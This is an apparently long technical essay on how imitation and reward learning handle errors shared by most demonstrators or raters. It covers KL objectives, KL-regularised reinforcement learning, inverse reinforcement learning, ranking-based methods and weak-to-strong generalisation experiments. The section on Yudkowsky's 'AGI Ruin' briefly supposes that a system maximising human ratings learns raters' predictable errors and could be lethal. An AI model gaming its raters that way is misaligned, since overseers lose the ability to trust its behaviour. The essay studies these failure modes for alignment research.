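Suppose −1 is a shared error and +1 is the right action, so the demonstrators are wrong 70 per cent of the time. A learner that minimises reverse KL chooses −1 and is wrong almost 100 per cent of the time. Its reverse KL from the demonstrators is only 0.36 nats, even though it ignores every correct demonstration. If +1 is the error instead, the demonstrators are wrong 30 per cent of the time and the same learner is almost never wrong. In both cases the learner picks the more common action, so a mode-seeking objective amplifies a majority error and removes a minority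 one, much as a vote does.

A single bell curve that covers both peaks also rarely produces the right action. Only about 8 per cent of its actions fall within 0.3 of +1, compared with nearly 30 per cent of the demonstrators' actions. It makes the shared mistake less often than they do, with about 21 per cent of its actions near −1, but most of the rest are mistakes that no demonstrator made. Which learner does more damage depends on the task. If −1 is an awkward grip and actions between the peaks would hit a glass, the policy that always chooses −1 is safer.

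An older method for noisy text has the same weakness. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) deals with summaries in which human writers included claims that were not in the source article. Cross-entropy makes a model cover these claims too. *Loss truncation* drops the examples with the highest loss as training proceeds, which brings the objective closer to total variation. It suits invented facts because they are scattered and hard to predict.

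A shared error is easy to predict. If 70 per cent of demonstrations show a mistake and 30 per cent show the right action, a policy fitted to them has a loss of 0.36 on each mistake and 1.20 on each right action. Dropping the 30 per cent of demonstrations with the highest loss would therefore remove every correct one.

### When the choice makes no difference

The four objectives can favour different policies only when the learner cannot match the demonstrators exactly, a condition that accounts of mode-seeking and mode-covering often omit. Each of the four divergences is zero only when π equals m. If the learner may use two bell curves instead of one, it can match the demonstrators exactly, and all four objectives then have the same best policy. That policy errs 70 per cent of the time, as the demonstrators do, so reverse KL does not amplify their error.

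The two objectives also nearly agree when the learner's policy is close to the teacher's but not identical. If the teacher splits 70/30 between two actions and the learner splits 72/28, the forward KL is 0.00098 nats and the reverse KL is 0.00097. Zucchet and Linderman prove more generally that the two objectives have almost the same gradient near an exact match, so a capable learner that starts close to its teacher follows nearly the same path under either.

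*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) observes that the equivalence also requires training to reach the global optimum, which rarely happens in practice. For example, a learner with two bell curves has enough capacity to cover both peaks, but if both curves start near −1, it ends up covering only that peak. Reverse KL evaluates only the actions that the learner takes, and neither curve produces actions near +1, so there is almost no signal to move either curve there.

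A small set of demonstrations may omit actions that the demonstrators sometimes take, and an objective that treats missing actions as impossible will steer the policy away from them. In situations where most people make mistakes, the right action is sometimes rare, so it may be among those missing.

Zucchet and Linderman studied limited capacity in a toy language model with 64 possible next words and far more contexts than its weights could store. They measured *entropy*, H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), which is higher the more evenly a policy spreads its choices. For forward KL they derive an exact result. Write the policy as π(a) = e^z(a) / Z, where z(a) is the score the network gives to action a and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The cross-entropy is then ln Z − Σ m(a) z(a). At the best fit, multiplying every score by a number slightly above one must leave this loss unchanged to first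 order, which requires Σ π(a) z(a) = Σ m(a) z(a). Substituting one sum for the other turns the cross-entropy into the policy's own entropy, so

H(π) = H(m) + D(m‖π),

where each term is an average over all contexts. A learner that can't match its teacher is thus more random than the teacher by exactly the remaining divergence. The bell curve obeys the same rule: the demonstrators' entropy is −0.27 (it can be negative for continuous actions), the divergence is 1.61, and the wide curve's entropy is 1.34.

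This identity held closely when Zucchet and Linderman checked it on OLMo 2, a family of open language models, using each model's most recent training data. They infer that such models tend to assign probability to continuations that the data would not contain, rather than be overconfident about common ones. A cloned policy with too little capacity therefore makes random errors of its own in addition to the errors it copies.

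Reverse KL has no such guarantee. In the toy model, it usually made the learner less random than its teacher, but it made the learner more random when there were too many contexts or the teacher's choices were too spread out. In the experiments with real language models, the learner's average randomness never rose above the teacher's. Still, mode-seeking is a tendency that depends on the task as well as the objective.

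### Lowering the temperature instead

Lowering the sampling temperature also favours the most probable actions, but it leaves the trained network unchanged. If a learner has matched a 70/30 split and the 70 per cent is a mistake, sampling at a temperature near zero gives as bad a result as training with reverse KL. However, the network still assigns 30 per cent probability to the other action, and anyone can recover that action by raising the temperature or looking at the probabilities. The single narrow curve over −1 learned with reverse KL contains no sign that some demonstrators acted differently.

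Lowering the temperature to T multiplies the spread of the wide bell curve by √T and leaves its centre unchanged. When the temperature is near zero, the learner takes the action −0.4 every time, which lies between the peaks and which no demonstrator took. Lowering the temperature picks out the most common behaviour only if training has preserved the separate peaks.

The two methods can also pick different peaks. A temperature near zero selects the highest point of the distribution, and a peak's height depends on its share divided by its width. Suppose the 30% of people who choose +1 have a standard deviation of 0.04, while the 70% who choose −1 have a standard deviation of 0.1. The peak at +1 is then slightly higher (0.3/0.04 = 7.5 against 0.7/0.1 = 7), so a learner that has matched both peaks takes +1 at a temperature near zero. A single bell curve fitted with reverse KL still does best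 over −1, because its divergence depends only on the peak's share.

Apart from any voting between demonstrators, a low temperature removes much of the excess probability that a limited cross-entropy learner assigns to unlikely actions. An improvement at low temperature can therefore come from suppressing the learner's own random errors, even if the demonstrators made none.

### Comparisons in language models and robots

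Zucchet and Linderman varied the divergence independently of whether the learner trains on its own answers or the teacher's, two choices that usually change together. They distilled each of three larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the small model's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both sources of text. Training on the model's own answers raised entropy somewhat, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of the divergence. Each result comes from a single training run, although the pattern was the same throughout.

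The effect can compound. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is the same model given extra information, such as feedback on how to solve the task. When Zucchet and Linderman used reverse KL to train a model this way on chemistry questions, its entropy collapsed because each loss of variety carried over into the next version of the teacher. The same loop could strengthen an error made in a modest majority of cases at first, but their experiment measured entropy and accuracy, so it does not show how often this happens.

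Neither direction of KL consistently gives higher accuracy. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared them on a 3-billion-parameter model with all other settings fixed. On questions about recent news that the model did not already know, forward KL reached 38 per cent and reverse KL 11 per cent. On tool use, where the model started at 34 per cent, forward KL reached 66 per cent and reverse KL 56 per cent. This fits the problem with the two bell curves near −1, since reverse KL gives little weight to answers that the learner almost never produces. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found forward KL better when used as a penalty to keep a model close to its original version while it learned from medical and general-knowledge questions.

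Reverse KL worked better than forward KL as a penalty during training on mathematical reasoning in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which suggests that forward KL kept the model more random than is useful for mathematics. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence* similarly argues that reverse KL has an advantage in distillation because small students do better when they concentrate on their teacher's main answers. The two sets of results are compatible, because dropping rare behaviour helps when it is mostly noise and hurts when the model still has to learn it.

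*UOPD* (2026), a method for training agents over many steps, applies reverse KL to the agent's actions that it keeps and forward KL to a teacher's corrections. This division makes sense if the corrections are right. But if the teacher makes the same mistake as other demonstrators, forward KL teaches it even to an agent that would rarely have made it.

For robots, the bigger change has been in what policies can represent. *Diffusion policies* build an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, which lets them represent a distribution with several separate peaks. Trained with forward KL, such a policy can learn to pass an obstacle on either side without colliding with it in the middle. Engineers who need speed still face limits on what a policy can represent. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods for learning control from recorded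 data into forward KL and reverse KL types. One of the reverse KL methods, SRPO, uses a diffusion model to guide the training of a policy that represents actions with a single bell curve, which is much faster to run. When the data contain several good routes, that policy has to pick one, so the choice of divergence matters again.

### Adding a reward

Many language models first imitate example answers and then go through *reinforcement learning*, which raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its earlier version. With reverse KL as the penalty, training maximises

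E_π[R(y)] − β D(π‖π_ref),

where R(y) is the reward for answer y, π_ref is the earlier model and β sets the strength of the penalty. A common expectation is that reverse KL makes the result mode-seeking and that switching to forward KL would preserve variety.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. *Mode collapse* means that a model stops producing all but one of its possible kinds of answer. They agree that the usual intuition holds for a restricted family such as a single bell curve, but a flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either divergence. What matters then is the target itself. For the objective above, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), so for any two answers

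ln [π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β.

Small differences in reward have large effects when the penalty is weak. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the better one becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable. Two answers that earn the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the earlier model, whatever the value of β. The target under a forward KL penalty has a different formula but also preserves this ratio.

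Suppose the earlier model is an imitator that makes a shared mistake 70 per cent of the time and gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time. If both answers receive the same reward, the best policy still has a 70 per cent error rate. If the rewards differ, a weaker penalty (a smaller β) shifts the policy further towards the answer with the higher reward. When the right answer's reward is 0.1 higher, that answer becomes the more common one once β is below 0.1/ln(70/30), or about 0.12, and at β = 0.05 it has a share of 76 per cent. If the people who assign the rewards share the mistake and give it 0.1 more, the error rate at β = 0.05 rises to about 95 per cent.

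Actual training can collapse further than this target. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the original model had favoured. Both answers were correct, so the test does not measure error, but it shows directly that training can turn a majority into near-unanimity. The formula alone would have kept the original ratio, so something in the training process must have contributed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes such collapse to maximising expected reward itself, and argues that too little exploration or too weak a penalty does not fully explain it.

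Limited model capacity may add to the collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that when a model cannot represent the target, a weak penalty pushes it towards a narrow set of valid answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) says that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but its proof shows only that every action that starts with a probability above zero keeps one above zero. The right answer can still become very rare. In the 70/30 example with a reward of 0.1 for the mistake and β = 0.01, its probability is about 0.00002, which is above zero but so low that a user would almost never see it.

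GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead of the divergence. Their method adds a bonus to answers that pass a reward threshold but that the earlier model rarely gave. The bonus is just large enough to make all answers above the threshold equally likely in the target distribution. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with this method produced the two answers about equally often. If a shared mistake and the right answer both pass the threshold, the method would bring the error rate to 50 per cent, whether it started at 70 or 30 per cent.

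## What a learner needs in order to recognise a shared error

When most demonstrators make the same mistake, a learner that copies their actions either repeats it or amplifies it. The learner could instead infer what the demonstrators wanted and pursue that. Suppose most demonstrators reach over a glass to get an orange and knock the glass down. A robot that inferred they wanted the orange on the plate and the glass upright could reach around the glass, even though few of them did.

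*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the demonstrator's reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action according to how much the demonstrator values it. The learner then plans the behaviour that earns the most reward. People don't always act in their own interest, so the inference also needs a model of how they err.

### Noisy rationality

Most methods assume that demonstrators are either optimal or *noisily rational*, according to Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. A noisily rational person takes better actions more often:

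P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions b. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they nearly always choose the best action. For two actions the formula simplifies to

ln [P(a) / P(b)] = β [Q(a) − Q(b)].

Suppose 60 per cent of demonstrators choose the wrong one of two actions. Fitting the model with β = 1 gives the wrong action a reward ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the right one. Doubling β halves this difference, but no positive β changes its sign, and more recordings only make the estimate more precise. A learner that maximises the inferred reward takes the wrong action every time, like the greedy imitator. The model assumes that the best action is always the most common, so it treats every error as random.

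When the same goal applies in several situations, inferring it pools evidence across them, which can correct a shared error or spread it to other situations. Suppose two situations are equally common and the right action is better by the same amount in both. Demonstrators are right 40 per cent of the time in one and 90 per cent in the other. A single value difference has to fit both, so at β = 1 the best estimate is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, in favour of the right action, and the learner acts correctly in both situations. A greedy imitator gets the first one wrong. But if demonstrators are right only 55 per cent of the time in the second situation, the average falls to 47.5 per cent and the learner is wrong in both, while the greedy imitator still gets the second one right.

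Shah and colleagues give an example of a mistake that noisy rationality cannot explain. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. People often underestimate how long work will take, but a learner whose model leaves out this bias has to attribute the late nights to something else. A learner that models the wrong bias can do worse. If it assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasure, it may infer that the student enjoys writing at night.

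But a systematic error can be informative if the learner knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing a path near a hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their path does not show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A learner that knows the person is an optimist can infer more from this mistake than from the rational choice. However, it is difficult to find out which bias a person has.

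### Any goal fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a learner cannot recognise a shared error from behaviour alone. The paper models a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases, and the learner observes only the resulting policy π = p(R). Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

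People who reach over the glass could therefore have any of these combinations of goal and planner:

- They want the orange and an upright glass, but misjudge how high the arm has to go.
- They want to knock the glass down, and they do it competently.
- They want the opposite of what the first explanation says, and they plan to get as little of what they want as possible, with the same misjudgement about the arm.

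All three predict exactly the same movements. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the policy perfectly, so extra recordings would not help.

Preferring simpler explanations is a natural response to the third, which sounds absurd, but this preference does not ensure that a learner recognises errors. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying any explanation's planner to its reward function produces the policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest explanation. A few more lines of code turn the policy into an empty explanation, such as a reward of one for whatever the demonstrators do and zero for everything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This empty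 explanation is therefore among the simplest available. It implies that the demonstrators never err, and a learner that maximised its reward would copy them exactly.

Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so a learner cannot use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, because in an artificial enough language any explanation can be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the empty ones. It has to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

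People often agree about each other's mistakes, so the theorem does not show that inferring goals is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner also needs normative assumptions before it can identify a common action as a mistake.

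### Learning the bias

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could learn a demonstrator's bias from data under weak assumptions. They assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the demonstrator's goal in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

In simulated grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties, each of twelve demonstrators followed a fixed planning method. One was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network learned to imitate a demonstrator's planning, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that would make the network produce the observed behaviour. When they knew the rewards for 7,000 tasks, they trained the network on those and then inferred the rewards in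 another 1,000. When they knew none of the rewards, they first trained the network on a simulated optimal planner and then adjusted its planning and the inferred rewards together.

The table shows how much reward an optimal planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred goals, averaged over the twelve demonstrators.

| Model of the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
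| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither | 2.6% |

Each set of demonstrations came from a single simulated demonstrator, so any bias affected the whole set. The learner could still recover most of the reward, but only with one of the additional assumptions. The last row is close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

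The improvement was smaller than the loss from planning with a neural network instead of an exact algorithm. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact algorithm recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network trained on known goals. The exact algorithm also beat both learned models on all five demonstrators that were biased but not noisy, although it had no model of their biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality often works in these grids because the learner can identify the best square as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches it. The biases in this test therefore often left the goal visible, but an error that consistently took people to the wrong square would be harder to correct. It would also violate the assumption that people are close to optimal.

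Known goals avoid that problem by providing an outside standard. Engineers could tell operators what to achieve in some practice tasks and record how they fall short. This works only if the operators make the same mistakes in other tasks, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

### Ranking the demonstrations

Another source of information is someone who can tell better attempts from worse ones. In Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, a method called T-REX learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to two attempts, the modelled probability that the second ranks higher is

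exp(R₂) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

Training adjusts the reward function to make the actual rankings as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that earns a high reward. This policy can outperform the best demonstration. For example, if people rank a demonstration in which a glass wobbles above one in which it falls, the reward for leaving the glass alone may be higher still, even though nobody demonstrated that.

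Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using twelve demonstrations per game from partly trained game-playing programs, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

The method removes errors that vary between attempts and that the ranker recognises. It can correct a mistake that every demonstrator makes, provided they make it to different degrees. But if every attempt contains exactly the same mistake, it adds the same amount to R₁ and R₂. The exponentials then share a factor that cancels from the probability, so the ranking provides no information about whether the behaviour is good or bad.

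The ranker can be wrong too. The ranking formula applies noisy rationality to the ranker instead of the demonstrator, so it treats ranking errors as random. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated random errors in up to about 15 per cent of pairs. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to compare the Atari demonstrations, and labelled each pair with the most common of six opinions. These labels were between 63 and 88 per cent accurate, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. But if most workers preferred attempts that contained a particular mistake, T-REX would learn to reward that mistake.

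### Adding noise on purpose

Rankings take time to collect. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which generates them automatically. D-REX trains a policy by behaviour cloning, then makes several worse versions by replacing increasing shares of its actions with random ones. It ranks attempts with fewer random actions above those with more, learns a reward function from this ranking as T-REX does, and uses that reward function to train a new policy.

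D-REX did better than the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated robot tasks and Atari games. On the hopping task its score was 77 per cent higher, 2,072 compared with 1,168. These scores come from the best of three training runs. The demonstrations again came from partly trained programs, so the results show that D-REX can compensate for the errors of unfinished training, which may not resemble human errors.

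Brown and colleagues explain that whatever becomes more common as noise increases is probably bad, and whatever becomes less common is probably good. This works for a random error, but a shared error reverses it. Suppose the cloned policy chooses the wrong one of two actions 60 per cent of the time. If a fraction ε of its actions are random, the error rate is

0.6(1 − ε) + 0.5ε = 0.6 − 0.1ε.

Adding noise makes this mistake less common, so the attempts that D-REX ranks highest contain it most often, and the learned reward favours it. If the error rate is 40 per cent instead, noise makes the mistake more common, so the learned reward penalises it. A majority vote would give the same result in both cases.

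Brown and colleagues checked that total scores fall as noise increases, but that check could easily miss this problem. A robot that moves randomly half the time will drop the fruit so often that its overall score falls, even if it knocks down fewer glasses. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks. Its method infers different levels of expertise within a mixed set of demonstrations, without needing an expert to rank them.

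### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

If the record includes the name of each demonstrator, a learner can try to work out whom to trust. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduce a method called ILEED that does this without any information about outcomes. It models demonstrator i as a mixture of an ideal policy π* and uniform guessing:

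πᵢ(a | s) = ρ π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/n,

where n is the number of actions and ρ is the demonstrator's skill, which can depend on the situation. The learner estimates everyone's skill and the ideal policy together. People whose actions look like guesses have little influence on the result.

Beliaev and colleagues used recordings of six people of varying skill who guided a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. ILEED succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time on average across seven combinations of these recordings, compared with 61.6 per cent for a version of behaviour cloning with memory. When both methods used all the recordings, each succeeded 78.0 per cent of the time.

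ILEED removes random errors by less skilled people, and it can also discount one person's habit. In the invented example with five demonstrators, Ben always grips the banana by the stem. The model cannot represent a consistent mistake, but if most others grip the middle, it can treat Ben as someone who chooses grips at random.

With the orange, ILEED discounts Dev, the only person who always goes round the glass. Three of the others always reach over it, and Eva does so in two attempts out of three. If reaching over is the ideal action, the best fit treats Dev as guessing and Eva as partly guessing, and gives the 15 recorded actions a probability of 1 in 54. If going round is ideal, the best fit treats the other four as guessing, and the probability is 1 in 4,096. Dev's perfect record with bananas doesn't help, because Ana's is equally good. ILEED therefore estimates skill partly from agreement,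 which is misleading when most people share a mistake.

When all the demonstrators have the same policy, there are no differences in skill to estimate. Beliaev and colleagues' proof that their method fits the data better than behaviour cloning also excludes this case.

### Looking for a consistent explanation

The method that Sagheb and Losey call Counterfactual Behaviour Cloning, or Counter-BC, needs neither names nor rankings. It assumes that all the demonstrations are attempts to convey one consistent policy, and that each recorded action is close to the one the person intended. For each recording (s, a), it considers every action a′ within a distance Δ of a and gives it the weight

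w(a′) = π(a′ | s) / Σ π(b | s),

where the sum runs over the actions b within that distance. The loss is −Σ w(a′) ln π(a′ | s). It is lowest when the policy confidently chooses one action within Δ of what the person did, whichever action that is.

In the earlier example, four people grip with 8, 9, 11 and 12 newtons. If Δ is 2 newtons, the only force within Δ of all four is 10 newtons, so the policy can satisfy every recording by always using 10. At Δ = 0 the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning. If Δ is too large, almost any consistent policy fits, and Sagheb and Losey found that performance could then fall below that of behaviour cloning.

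They tested Counter-BC on their air hockey task, with 20 people as teachers. Over 50 test runs for each method, the choice of method had a large effect on how often the robot hit the puck (F = 39.8, p < 0.001), and the robot hit it more often with Counter-BC than with each of three alternatives. In simulations where demonstrators usually took the ideal action but sometimes made random errors, a method that favours the most common action, much as a mode-seeking objective does, occasionally did better than Counter-BC.

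Counter-BC removes small errors that scatter around the intended action. If everyone squeezes too hard, with 11, 12 and 13 newtons instead of 10, then at Δ = 2 only forces between 11 and 13 are compatible with all three recordings. Increasing Δ to 3 widens the range to between 10 and 14, but those recordings give no reason to choose 10 over the other forces. Similar situations in which people used the right force could help, if a simple policy that fits them also gives 10 here. This would work only if the shared error were small and limited to a few situations.

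### Separating the action from the disturbance

A shared error sometimes comes from the conditions in which people gave their demonstrations. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a pilot who flies a small drone in a persistent wind. The recorded heading combines the pilot's intention with the effect of the wind. The wind has also been pushing the drone off course, so its position is correlated with the error in its heading. An imitator that doesn't measure the wind mistakes this correlation for part of the pilot's policy.

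*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with *instrumental variables*, a technique from econometrics. An instrument is a quantity that affects the situation but is unrelated to the disturbance in the action.

In a simplified example, a drone starts at a position z to the right of its course, and the wind moves it a further w, so its position is s = z + w. The pilot tries to correct the whole distance by steering −s, but the wind also adds w to the recorded action, giving a = −s + w. Suppose z and w are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. A learner that fits a straight line to a and s by ordinary regression gets the slope

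Cov(a, s) / Var(s) = −1 + Cov(w, s) / Var(s) = −1 + 1/2 = −0.5.

The cloned policy therefore corrects only half the distance, and more flights in similar conditions would not change this. The starting position z can serve as an instrument because it affects s and is unrelated to the wind. The corresponding estimate is

Cov(a, z) / Cov(s, z) = −1/1 = −1,

which is the pilot's actual policy.

Swamy and colleagues developed two algorithms based on this idea, one that can use a simulator and one that needs only the recorded data. Both compared favourably with behaviour cloning on simulated control tasks. The approach requires a valid instrument and assumes that the disturbance is added to the intended action. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) adds a test for whether a candidate instrument is valid and allows disturbances that affect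 actions over several time steps.

An instrument can remove a shared error even if every pilot flew in the same wind and nobody demonstrated the right action, but it cannot remove a constant error. If the wind always blows from the left with the same average strength, the slope is still correct, but the fitted policy steers slightly to the right even when the drone is on course. The method also recovers only what the pilots intended. If they all learned to correct only half the distance, the estimate with the instrument is −0.5, and the learner copies their mistake.

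## Controlled experiments with equal error rates and different error patterns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people who rate an AI system's behaviour make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a learner that predicts their ratings well will predict the errors too. He expects a system that perfectly maximised such ratings to be lethal. A common reply is that neural networks tolerate extremely noisy labels, so biased ratings should reduce performance only slightly. The experiments below test Yudkowsky's claim that learners pick up predictable errors.

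### Noisy labels and biased raters

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. For each correctly labelled image, they added up to 100 images with labels drawn at random. At 100 to one, the right label made up 10.9 per cent of the labels and each of the nine wrong ones 9.9 per cent, yet the best network classified 91 per cent of test digits correctly. The noise mainly increased the amount of data the network needed. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, it needed 2,000 correctly labelled images with ten randomly labelled images for each, and 10,000 with 50 for each.

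They also made some wrong labels more common than others. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one, which is also when a vote among demonstrators fails.

In all of these tests, the chance of a wrong label depended on the digit but not on the image. Suppose instead that annotators label every 4 with a closed top as a 9 and label everything else correctly. If a tenth of all digits are 4s and a tenth of those have closed tops, only 1 per cent of the labels are wrong. But a network can detect a closed top, so one that fits the labels well will misclassify those 4s every time. In Rolnick and colleagues' test at a ratio of 20 to one, about 86 per cent of the labels were wrong, but the networks did well because the right label was still the most common one for every recognisable type of image.

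Yudkowsky's raters make systematic errors, like the annotators who misread closed-top 4s. Showing that a model tolerates random errors is therefore no evidence against his claim. A fair test has to change the pattern of errors while keeping their number the same.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The cleanest such test is in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study by OpenAI researchers that used small language models as stand-ins for fallible human supervisors. The researchers trained a small model on true answers and had it label new examples, then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on true answers, which gave a ceiling on what the student could achieve.

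Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The fraction of the accuracy gap recovered is 0 if the student is only as accurate as its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling, which is the same student's accuracy when trained on true labels. In a side experiment on photographs, the supervisor was an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6 per cent. The student reached 64.2 per cent when trained on the supervisor's labels and 74.9 per cent when trained on true labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, a fraction of 0.415.

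Burns and colleagues tested students on 22 sets of two-choice language questions. Students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even from very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. When students predicted which chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

These results show that a student can outperform its supervisor, but they cover only one pattern of errors, the mistakes small language models make. In the appendix, Burns and colleagues deliberately introduced other patterns.

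### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

The first planted-error experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions with proposed answers that a model has to mark right or wrong. Burns and colleagues used *linear probing*, which means they trained only a linear classifier on the internal features that a medium-sized model computes for each item. The supervisor used the first k features and the student could use more, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, including the mistakes, by ignoring the extra features. Supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled items and then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

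Students trained on these labels did little better than their supervisors. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. These students agreed considerably more often than that, so they must have copied some of their supervisors' mistakes.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's labels with true answers, reversing some at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers randomly reversed some labels from a classifier with 300 features. The students ended up about as accurate as the classifier had been before the reversals. Training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, much as averaging many operators' grip forces removes their scatter but leaves their common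 bias.

Next they compared six labellers with the same accuracy on other language datasets. One was the ordinary small model. For the other five, they started from the true answers and reversed as many as the small model got wrong. The five labellers differed only in which items they got wrong:

- random items
- the items with the longest prompts
- the items with the shortest prompts
- the items on which the ceiling model was least confident
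- the items that the ceiling model got right most confidently

The performance gap recovered varied widely between labellers, although all were equally accurate. The course of training also differed. With the small model's labels, students often learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later. Students learned the errors much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest prompts. That labeller follows a simple rule, giving the correct answer up to a certain length and the opposite answer beyond it. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

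The same rise and fall in accuracy appeared in the main experiments when the student was much larger than its supervisor. Accuracy often began to drop well before the student had gone through the data once, so memorising particular examples could not explain the drop. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that point requires the true answers. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training on a supervisor's labels should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. More data therefore helps against random errors but can make a student copy systematic ones more faithfully.

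### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

In the last planted-error experiment, Burns and colleagues did not change the small supervisor model's mistakes but made them trivial to copy. They added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's answer and asking the student for its own. The student could match its training labels perfectly by repeating the supervisor's answer.

The average performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 in the original tasks to 0.002 ± 0.003. The supervisor was the same, so the drop came from a change in what the student could observe, as with the light sensor that made an operator's errors predictable.

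Burns and colleagues also tested a *confidence loss*, which lets the student's answers differ from the supervisor's. It replaces the supervisor's label with a weighted average of that label and the student's current answer, rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the weight on the student's answer was as high as 0.75. If the supervisor gives "right" a probability of 1 and the student leans towards "wrong", the new target gives "right" a probability of 0.25, so training pushes the student further towards "wrong". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. With the supervisor's answer in the prompt, the average was only 0.046 ± 0.108.

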